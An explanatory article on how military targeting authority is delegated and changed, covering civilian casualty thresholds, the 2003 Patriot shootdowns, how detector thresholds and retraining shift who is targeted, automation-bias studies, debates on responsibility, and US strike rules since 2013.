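# Disclosure of changes to targeting authority in military AI

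## Targeting authority and how it is changed

Targeting authority is the power to approve an attack on a target. A named level of command holds it and passes it down under stated conditions, for example only for certain kinds of target, or only where the attack is expected to harm few civilians. NATO calls this power "target engagement authority". Under *AJP-3.9*, NATO's doctrine for joint targeting, a commander who has received it may delegate it again if the orders permit, after considering factors such as the set of targets, the level of risk and the likely collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property).

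Armed forces change the conditions on targeting authority during wars. They announce some changes at press conferences, while others become public because a reporter finds them or a court orders the release of documents. Whether outsiders can follow a change depends a good deal on which document contains it and which step of the approval process it alters.

### How an attack gets approved

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine for joint targeting, divides the work into six phases. The commander states objectives and gives guidance; staff officers develop targets and list them; planners match weapons to targets and estimate the effects; the commander approves a prioritised list; units plan and carry out the missions; and analysts assess the results. Staffs do this well in advance for planned targets ("deliberate targeting") and quickly for targets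 that turn up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours ("dynamic targeting").

The hurried version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor detects something that might be a target, and further sensors establish where it is and what it is. Positive identification, in NATO's definition, provides "reasonable certainty" that it is a valid military objective, and covers both function and location. Operators then keep it in view; if they lose it, they probably have to fix it again. In the "target" step, operations staff check the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders that tell forces when, where and against whom they may use force) and any special restrictions. They choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, and someone with the authority approves or refuses the attack. The order then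 goes to the unit that will carry it out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may do everything from finding to striking, with a "much abbreviated" approval process.

American forces estimate civilian harm using a method called collateral damage estimation. Targets that threaten more harm are assigned higher levels, which require more precautions and eventually a more senior approver. Lawfare reports that the exact approval criteria remain classified. *Targeting* (Van Hoofstat, 2017), a set of training slides, shows what the approver might see. It includes a sample entry for a headquarters whose forces threaten civilians in Tripoli. The target is at level 5, the level at which analysts estimate casualties, and the entry lists 250 for an attack by day and 12 for one by night. It ends with an instruction to attack at night only.

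A military lawyer advises the commander throughout on the law, agreements with host nations and the meaning of the rules of engagement, but the commander makes the decision. If the likely collateral damage exceeds the criteria for the theatre of operations, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

Troops under fire do not go through this process. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's standing rules of engagement, every unit commander has the right and obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

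### Civilian casualty thresholds

A civilian casualty threshold is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher level of command. The American version was called the "non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value", and it also counted injuries. Adams (2017), a military lawyer, describes it as the limit of a decision maker's own authority. Above the limit, approval moves from the commander in immediate control of the fight to the highest levels of government. At a value of zero, a commander may hit only targets where no civilian is expected to die. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) gives a machine-gun emplacement as the typical example. There is no clear formula for choosing the number. A former official quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*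 said officers simply set a value and attached a level of commander to it.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who later helped to run the air war against Islamic State, told the trade newspaper Defense Daily where the numbers came from. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into his car in Kandahar. A lawyer at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the Tampa, Florida, headquarters that runs American operations in the Middle East, objected that nobody could identify the four people around him. The general in charge held fire and Omar drove away. Some months later CENTCOM held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six and an estimate of four could go ahead without an argument. This is the account of one participant, who plainly resented the lawyers. But it helps explain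 how the threshold also gives commanders permission to strike when the estimate is below it, which Adams's description of the threshold as a procedural hurdle leaves out.

The number was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later it varied with the importance of the target. Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander.

None of these figures is a legal limit. Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, forbids an attack where the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack that kills two civilians for no real advantage can break that rule even if the threshold is five, and an attack well over the threshold can be lawful. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, complained to Defense Daily that a value of zero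 went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

A threshold also depends entirely on the estimate that staff compare with it. If the estimate misses the civilians at a target, even a low threshold will not send the strike up the chain of command. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting for Iraq in 2003, recalled using old census figures and said the Pentagon never checked its predictions against the deaths that followed. The American general who approved a single bomb against two snipers in Mosul on 17 March 2017 did not know that more than 100 civilians were in the building. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, killing them. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused the strike had he known.

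In 2018 the Pentagon dropped the cut-off values, which a spokesman told Defense Daily had been neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought the department had lost the only tool that forced a conversation about acceptable harm. Chris Woods of the monitoring group Airwars said lower values meant fewer civilian deaths, though he cited no figures. Garlasco partly agreed with the Pentagon, because he saw little purpose in limiting a number that nobody can trust.

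The change, made in a classified instruction on damage estimation, went almost unnoticed. The unclassified *Joint Publication 3-60*, dated September of the same year, opens with a list of twelve revisions, none of which concerns casualty thresholds. This omission is not necessarily concealment, since the values belonged in the classified instruction. The publication does state that quantified casualty estimates alone shall not determine whether to authorise a strike or refer it upwards. That sentence is consistent with the change, but nobody could have inferred the change from it.

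### How authority moved down in Iraq and Syria

The air war against Islamic State is a well-documented example of delegation. Until late 2015, nearly every American strike in Iraq and Syria that put civilians at risk needed formal approval from CENTCOM's four-star commander. According to Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016), the Pentagon then moved much of this authority to commanders in the field over about six months. Some decisions went to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who led the campaign, and others to officers below him. The riskiest strikes might still go to CENTCOM's commander for approval.

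Authority moved in two ways. One was by expected harm. "It's how many civilians we believe are potentially at risk," said Colonel Steve Warren, the military spokesman in Baghdad, who gave no numbers. The sample entry from the training slides, a night attack with an estimate of 12, shows how this could work. If the field commander's limit were zero, the attack would go to Tampa for approval. If the limit were raised to 15, the field commander could approve it, even though the target, the estimate and the lawyer's advice would be the same.

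The other way to delegate authority was by type of target. Warren gave the example of oil trucks: once headquarters had seen enough requests to bomb them, it could tell the field that it no longer needed to review that type. Headquarters can do this without changing any casualty figure. It replaces a series of judgements about particular trucks with one standing judgement about trucks, and the lower commander then decides only whether the vehicle on the screen belongs to the approved type and whether the particular attack is lawful.

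Warren insisted that the change would speed up strikes without increasing civilian casualties. A Military Times headline the day before had reported the opposite. Gersten's recollections partly support Warren. Whenever he called General Lloyd Austin, then head of CENTCOM, to ask for a limit of 15, Austin told him to do what he thought best. If headquarters never refused, letting lower-level commanders decide would change few outcomes. But Austin heard only the requests that an officer thought worth waking him for. Having to call may have deterred officers from pursuing some strikes, which nobody counted, and removing that requirement would also remove any such deterrent.

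### Software that recommends and weapons that select

Software now does part of this work. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data rather than from rules people wrote. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person who approves the attack. It need not be a learned system.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The Pentagon classifies weapons more by what the person does than by how sophisticated the machine is. With a human *in* the loop, a person chooses the target or specific group of targets and must start each attack, as with a missile that homes in on a target its operator picked. With a human *on* the loop, the system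 starts attacks while a person watches and can stop them. When nobody needs to intervene after activation, the human is usually said to be "out of the loop".

These categories leave out software that only draws up a list of targets for an officer, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover systems that are not weapons. The software is excluded however much the officer relies on the list. The officer formally holds the targeting authority, but the software determines which targets the officer sees. That selection depends partly on the operating threshold, a setting for the confidence score above which a learned system reports an object as a target.

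Less prominent software has been part of the targeting chain for years. American analysts estimate collateral damage with the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, and the Pentagon told Defense Daily that it routinely updates the method behind such estimates. It also said that producing statistics on how well a given tool prevents casualties was not practical. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, rejected that claim. Such an update can change who has the authority to approve a strike, even without a new order. For example, a commander with a limit of 15 cannot approve a strike on a target with an estimate of 16, but can if a revised model lowers the estimate to 14.

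### The instruments of change

At least six kinds of instrument can change who approves an attack, or on what conditions. The American arrangements look roughly like this.

| Instrument | Who signs it | Does it bind? | Normally published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Congress passes it and the President signs; treaties need ratification | Yes, the whole government | Yes |
| Presidential policy | The President | Yes, the executive branch, until a president changes it | Sometimes, often only in outline |
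| Department directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | Yes, the department, subject to any waivers it allows | Usually |
| Doctrine | A senior officer for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Yes, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances | Often |
| Rules of engagement | The Secretary of Defense for the standing rules; commanders for each mission | Yes, as orders | No |
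| Software settings | Often nobody in the chain of command; an engineer, contractor or operator makes the change | Not formally, though they shape what users see | No |

Publishing a policy does not guarantee that people know where it applies. President Obama announced in May 2013 that no lethal strike against a terrorist would go ahead without "near-certainty" that no civilian would be killed or injured. *Obama administration eases policy on preventing civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria* (Dilanian, 2014) reported the White House's statement that the bombing already under way in those two countries did not have to meet the standard.

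Directives, such as the one on autonomous weapons that Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued in 2012, are generally public. Instructions from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs rank below directives, and only some are public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) governed no-strike lists and damage estimation. The Director of the Joint Staff signed it for the Chairman, it took effect "upon receipt", and copies went to the Secretary of State, the Director of Central Intelligence, and others. The text was released under the Freedom of Information Act. Its successor, which has no casualty cut-off values, is classified.

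Doctrine is the easiest of the military documents to find. The U.S. Air Force's *Targeting* is on a public website. The British government has hosted NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2017) since July 2017 and last updated the page in November 2021. American joint doctrine is authoritative by its own terms, and commanders are to follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. Doctrine sets out procedure and roles but seldom specifies which commander may approve which strike in a particular war. In NATO, that information goes into an annex to the operation plan, while the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves the sets of targets and the rules of engagement.

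Rules of engagement matter most during an operation and are the hardest for outsiders to see. The Secretary of Defense approves the American standing rules and the Chairman issues them. Commanders at every level then write rules for their own missions, which must be consistent with their superiors' rules and with the law. *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for American military lawyers, contains only extracts from the standing rules because they are classified SECRET. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law distributes an open handbook on rules of engagement to interested students and institutions, but it is a general guide and does not reveal the rules in force for a particular operation. Outsiders cannot reconstruct those rules from the treaties either. Carswell points out that the law does not translate easily into coherent operational guidance, so two armies bound by the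 same law may give their soldiers different orders.

Software settings do not fit the table well. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons within its scope to be tested again after a change to the system's operating state, including one caused by machine learning. This is an internal check that does not notify anyone outside the department.

### What the law leaves open, and what to ask

The law of armed conflict governs every attack, whichever instrument authorised it. Attackers must distinguish civilians from military objectives, avoid causing excessive harm and take feasible precautions. NATO also requires a legal assessment before any engagement in an armed conflict. But the law does not generally require states to publish their rules of engagement or announce changes to them. Any duty to disclose must come from another source, such as a domestic statute, a court or a political promise.

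The same questions therefore apply to each change of authority:

- What changed, and through which instrument?
- When did it take effect?
- Who was told: the troops, the legislature, allies, the public?
- When did each of them learn of it, and in how much detail?
- By what route did it come out: an announcement, a report, a court order or a leak?

The disclosure lag is the time between a change taking effect and the public first learning its content. For the delegation in Iraq and Syria, it was up to six months. The shift began around October 2015, the month Defense Secretary Ash Carter publicly announced a revised strategy for the war. USA Today reported the shift on 19 April 2016, and Warren confirmed it the next day. He explained how the delegation worked and named one type of target, but he gave no thresholds and did not say whether Congress or the coalition partners had heard about it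 earlier.

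## How authority given to a learned system differs from authority given to a person

When the Pentagon moved the authority to approve strikes from officers in Tampa to commanders in Iraq, those commanders could read the order, call headquarters with questions and face a court martial for abusing their authority. Armed forces can also give part of this authority to software. They do so formally with an autonomous weapon, and less visibly with a decision-support system, which takes over the intelligence analysts' job of picking out objects for an officer to consider.

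### Orders, examples and settings

A commander can use one sentence to order subordinates to destroy mobile missile launchers. That order leaves out a great deal, such as what to do about a launcher parked beside a clinic or one whose crew is waving a white flag. Subordinates fill these gaps using their training, the rules of engagement and their sense of what the commander is trying to achieve, and they ask when these aren't enough.

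A person can be told in a sentence to look for missile launchers, but an image detector, a simple kind of learned system, has to be trained on examples. Engineers collect images, people mark the launchers in them, and a training program adjusts the detector's numerical weights until its scores mostly match the marks. The instruction to look for launchers then consists of those examples plus the operating threshold, which is the score at which the detector reports a launcher. If the examples include few launchers under camouflage nets and no civilian lorries carrying pipes, the detector will tend to miss the netted launchers and may flag the lorries, although nobody decided that pipe lorries were targets. Language models do accept written instructions, but how they apply them also depends on their training, and nobody can determine its effects by reading the instructions.

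People use context that no sensor supplies. An officer may know that a ceasefire starts at noon or that a village is holding funerals that day. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, gives the example of a child crouched by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers infer intent in such scenes, while a computer only compares pixels with patterns from its training. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where the surroundings are simpler. He also notes that some defence leaders, including former Google chief Eric Schmidt, treat computers' limits in ground combat as temporary.

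A person can also balk, as the lawyer did over the strike on Mullah Omar. Designers can approximate this by having the software refer low-scoring objects to a human. But a learned system can give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training data, and the officer then cannot tell from the screen that the score is little better than a guess.

Authority given to a learned system can also affect many more decisions than authority given to a person. Letting one more officer approve strikes adds only as many decisions as one officer can make in a day. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program that includes machine learning. Twenty people using the system performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support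 staff. Any mistakes such a program makes would occur at that same pace.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Some of these problems are older than machine learning. The Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, works from rules that engineers wrote. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the guidance that came with the first Patriots in 1984 told units not to use automatic mode. However, ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step, and crews in the 1991 Gulf War switched to automatic against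 Iraqi Scuds. They used a switch already on the console, and it moved the power to start an attack from the operator to the program. The Army was impressed and kept using automatic mode after the war. Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers in 1992, but it had no effect.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when the Patriot system showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. The system had queried the aircraft's identification transponder and received no reply, most likely because the transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

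The crew had obeyed its rules of engagement, which allowed it to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence but did not specify what counted as one. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the criteria in the Patriot's computer were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A Tornado coming in to land fitted them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. In effect, the broad criteria enlarged the crew's authority to fire, although the written rules had not changed.

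The board also listed other causes. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the tragedy, though working systems elsewhere might have prevented it. The board did not rank the causes.

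Commanders responded to the loss by putting launchers on standby, so that someone would have to bring them back to ready before the system could fire, but they left the system in automatic mode. In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. A human crew would have prepared without firing, but with the batteries in automatic mode, the order had the same effect as an order to fire. The first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a Navy F/A-18.

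US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post story reproduced in the AI Incident Database. All three groups relied on the same kind of system, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than three independent sightings would have been.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, then withdrew their authority to engage anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing that summer advised crews to run the system manually and avoid "autonomous fire units". The phrase may mean batteries out of contact with headquarters, which is how the British board used "autonomous".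 The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot's protocol was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, whereas the war involved nine engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. The panel wanted operators to have more control.

The public learned about the criteria on 14 May 2004, nearly fourteen months after the Tornado was lost, when Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, placed the inquiry's summary in the House of Commons library. Caplin (2004) listed the failed transponder, the wide criteria and the weak rules of engagement among the causes. The summary explained what was wrong with the criteria but did not print them. Central Command announced its own findings the same day. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, the Pentagon's news story about them, attributed the misidentification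 to the transponder and reported that the crew had acted within procedures and rules.

### When nobody wrote the rule

British investigators could identify the Patriot's criteria and judge them too broad, and an engineer could then tighten them. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that the same kind of failure can now sit in training data and model weights. Changes there are harder to follow because a detector's weights are a long list of numbers, none of which defines a launcher. To find out what the detector treats as a launcher, engineers have to run it on examples, and they will learn whether it mistakes a lorry carrying pipes for one only if the examples include such lorries.

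Every copy of a trained model also has the same weights. If the model mistakes a shadow on a roof for a launcher at one headquarters, it will make the same mistake at every other headquarters that gives it the same image. Human analysts make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague may catch them. The difference is partly one of degree, because people trained the same way can also share a mistake. All the Patriot crews had learned to trust their system because one army had trained them. Uniformity also makes models easier to correct, since engineers can send a new version to every headquarters at once. Hawley found that the Army, by contrast, had still not substantially lengthened Patriot training fourteen years after the shootdowns.

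Retraining can change who is at risk of attack without anyone intending it. In an invented example, engineers retrain the launcher detector on recent images, including some of flatbed lorries that turned out to carry rockets. On the standard test, the new version finds more launchers and makes fewer mistakes overall. It also flags more civilian lorries with long loads, but even the engineers may not know this, because the test hardly covers such lorries. When American headquarters stopped reviewing strikes on oil trucks in Iraq and Syria, Colonel Warren could explain the change to reporters in a sentence, because somebody had decided to make it. The retrained detector also makes a class of vehicles easier to nominate for attack, but the engineers could announce only a new version, because nobody made a decision about lorries.

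Directive 3000.09 requires retesting for weapons but not for a detector that only recommends targets, so any check on the detector's retraining has to come from another rule.

### Moving the operating threshold

Engineers do not even have to retrain the model. In an example with invented numbers, a detector examines 10,000 objects in satellite and drone images, of which 200 are real launchers. It scores each object and reports those above the operating threshold. A team of officers has seven hours in all to review the reported objects.

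| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real launchers reported, out of 200 | 120 (60%) | 170 (85%) |
| Other objects wrongly reported, out of 9,800 | about 20 (0.2%) | 98 (1%) |
| Nominations to review | about 140 | 268 |
| Share of nominations that are wrong | 14% | 37% |
| Review time per nomination | about 3 minutes | about 1.6 minutes |

Lowering the threshold adds 50 real launchers and 78 mistakes, so most of the additional nominations are wrong. It also cuts the number of unreported launchers from 80 to 30. If those launchers are firing at a city, a commander might reasonably accept the extra mistakes. The law does not forbid the lower setting as such, but the officers must still satisfy themselves about each target.

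At the low threshold, however, the officers have about half as long to review each target, 1.6 minutes instead of three. Suppose that with three minutes they catch nine mistakes in ten. At the high threshold, about two wrong targets get through. At the low threshold, about ten get through if the officers still catch nine in ten, and about 20 if the shorter time means they catch only eight in ten. The same officers approve the attacks under the same rules of engagement and the same requirement of positive identification. The only change was to a number in a configuration file. Even 1.6 minutes is far longer than the few seconds described in early press reports from Gaza, which Kahn and colleagues consider probably incorrect.

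Moving the software to another place can have a similar effect. If the detector keeps its high threshold but is sent to a district with only 20 launchers among 10,000 objects, it reports 12 launchers and about 20 other things, so more than half of its nominations are wrong. The threshold is the same, and the detector is as good as before at telling launchers from other objects. Patriot missile units faced an extreme version of this problem in Iraq. The Defense Science Board estimated that they had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown.

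A civilian casualty threshold sends difficult cases to a more senior commander, but an operating threshold does not. Objects that score below the operating threshold are not shown, and nobody more senior receives the cases just above it. A notice of a change to the operating threshold could report the effects, such as the expected share of wrong nominations, without giving the threshold itself.

### How reviewers treat machine advice

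The example depends on how many mistakes the reviewers catch. Psychologists call undue trust in a machine's output "automation bias." The opposite is "algorithm aversion," people's habit of ignoring a program that is more reliable than they assume.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants used features such as tail shape to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was obscured and they had either ten or seven seconds to look. In most of these rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it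 was described as extensively tested or still being tested, and whether its advice was correct.

People changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. The estimated rate at which they followed an AI varied with how much they knew about AI. It was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with a modest background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI leads to overconfidence in it. Participants who had done well during practice were also less likely to change their answers.

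Changing an answer was not always a mistake, though, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than chance. People who do that poorly at a task have good reason to listen to an adviser, so the experiment shows more about when people defer than about when deferring is a mistake.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, while the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. When they counted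 only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, they estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which the paper presents as evidence that aversion is much more common than bias. The figure probably exaggerates the aversion. The cadets' 516 trials are about the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust from confidence in a first answer.

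The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The experimenters had made the advice right or wrong at random, whatever the description, so the label carried no information about accuracy, yet the paper treats the switching as a sign of well-judged trust. In an operations room, a retrained model could easily keep the reputation of the version it replaced.

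Work outside the military suggests that laboratory studies may overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in their tasks, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. But a review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people make more automation bias errors with a program that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A high operating threshold might therefore give officers a more accurate list but also make them less careful with it.

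On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments give that worry some support, but they don't establish how often targeting officers would approve mistakes, because West Point cadets answering a survey for a few bonus points differ from experienced officers near the end of a shift. An armed force could get a better estimate by slipping known mistakes into its officers' lists and counting how many they approve.

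### Who answers for a wrong target

An officer who orders an unlawful attack can go to prison, whereas withdrawing a detector from service punishes no one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow built an influential argument on this difference in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and asks whom we should hold responsible.

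Sparrow considers whether the people who designed the system, the commander who ordered its use or the machine itself could be held responsible for an unjustified killing. The designers may have warned that the system could choose the wrong targets, and a system that learns will do things they could neither predict nor control. The commander did not choose the target and could not have foreseen the choice. The machine chose the target but cannot suffer, so it cannot be punished in any meaningful sense. As Schieman explains, Sparrow concludes that if fighting justly requires someone who can properly answer for an unjustified killing, and nobody can here, then using such weapons is wrong however accurate they are.

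The usual reply is that the commander who deploys the weapon can answer for it. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already solves the problem. Armies routinely hold people responsible for actions they did not take themselves, and people at each level can answer for their own part, from setting the conditions of use to giving the order. Similarly, a commander who orders artillery fire near a village is responsible for that decision, even without choosing where every shell lands. Some philosophers go further and propose that an officeholder publicly accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do.

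Simpson and Müller instead compare autonomous weapons with other engineered products, for which society sets a tolerance level, the amount of failure it will accept. They conclude that the level for these weapons does not have to be zero, because exposing people to some risk can be permissible. On this view, some accidental deaths would be nobody's crime, as when a bridge that meets every standard collapses in a freak storm. Somebody must then set and enforce this level, and Simpson and Müller end by asking who is responsible for regulation.

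Sparrow's argument is strongest against a machine far more independent than the launcher detector. With a detector, an officer approves each target and is an obvious person to hold responsible. But the reply about commanders also has a weakness, because it holds only if they know what they are deploying. A commander who chose the low threshold after seeing that 37% of nominations would be wrong can fairly be held responsible for the result. One who never heard that an engineer had lowered it is in much the same position as Sparrow's commander, even though the software is simple. The chain of command must therefore be told about changes to settings before anyone in it can be held responsible.

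The Patriot inquiries show how blame can be assigned. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. According to the British summary, the Tornado's crew had not misused its transponder, the Patriot crew had followed its rules, and the missile criteria were partly to blame. The summary does not name whoever chose those criteria.

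Sparrow later softened his position. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he accepted that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics had acknowledged, and he put more weight on whether using such weapons shows respect for the people they kill.

### People misidentify targets too

A fair comparison has to include human error. Ramos wrote about human judgement because his own had failed. In August 2009, he was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, provided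 a person still made the decision.

In the same war as the Patriot shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy system. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification, so more human control would not have saved the airliner. Despite his criticism, Hawley still supports automatic engagement against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators.

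Software can keep better records of its decisions than a person can. For every target nomination, it can store the image, the score, the threshold, the model version and the time the officer spent reviewing it. Investigators can run the same image through the same version again, but they cannot have a person repeat a decision under the same conditions. They can also count the system's mistakes over thousands of cases. If all of that information survives, a change in the threshold may be easier to prove afterwards than a change in what a colonel was willing to approve.

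But designers have to build in such records, and armed forces have to keep them. Although the Patriot was one of the most automated weapons of its day, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong. With a learned system, the records have to include each old version of the model, because a retrained model may score the same picture differently.

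## United States strike rules since 2013

American presidents have changed the rules for killing terrorism suspects outside war zones five times since 2013. Each change moved decisions between the White House and military commanders and involved no machine-learning system, so outsiders should have found it easier to follow than the retraining of a target-detection model. Outsiders usually learned within weeks that the rules had changed, but they waited between nine months and three and a half years for the texts of the 2013, 2017 and 2022 rules.

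The killings began with a drone strike in Yemen in 2002. The ACLU's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Department of Defense* (2023), a complaint filed to obtain one version of the rules, dates the first formal rules to May 2013. According to a leaked study described in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 already required approval from seven decision makers, including the president, any of whom could block a strike.

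### Obama's guidance of 2013

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*, dated 22 May 2013 and usually called the Presidential Policy Guidance, covered strikes and capture operations outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities". The administration later said those areas were Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, according to the Just Security post *The Presidential Policy Guidance for targeting and capture*.

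Approval came in two stages. An agency such as the Defense Department first wrote an operational plan that set out its objectives, the legal basis, the aircraft and other assets it might use, and how long the authority would last. Government lawyers, then the deputy heads of the national security departments, and then the department heads reviewed the plan before the president decided whether to approve it.

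The agency then nominated people by name. The National Counterterrorism Center assessed each nominee, and the lawyers and deputies conducted another review. The agency head could approve the killing only if all the other department heads agreed and the president already knew of the decision. The agency head could not delegate this power. If the department heads disagreed, or if the target was an American, the president decided. For targets other than named people, such as a vehicle packed with explosives, the agency followed an internal process described in its plan.

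Under the guidance, an agency could strike a named person only if that person posed a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons" and capture was infeasible. The agency also needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill any non-combatant. The requirement about non-combatants limits the chance of any civilian harm, unlike a civilian casualty threshold. The guidance did not express near certainty as a percentage, but agencies were to work out common procedures for assessing it. The president could approve exceptions.

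The guidance also required agencies to notify "appropriate Members of the Congress" of each new plan, each expansion of authority under a plan and each operation. Those members were to receive an update every three months on the people approved for killing.

### Trump's replacement of 2017

In October 2017 the Trump administration adopted new rules, *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (White House, 2017), which moved high-level review from individual targets to whole campaigns. An agency proposed "operating principles", which could cover a "persistent campaign", and specified who could approve strikes. The president had to approve action against any group that no earlier proposal covered, and in two other situations that are largely redacted. In other cases the deputy heads of departments could give final approval. Commanders could then choose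 targets without sending each name to Washington. Savage (2021), a New York Times reporter, wrote that Obama centralised the review of individuals, while Trump set standards for particular countries and left the rest to the operators.

The 2017 rules also changed the threat test. Under Obama, a named person had to pose a continuing, imminent threat. Now it was enough for the person's group to pose such a threat or to be engaged in ongoing hostilities against the United States, so a low-ranking fighter who threatened no American could become a target because of his membership.

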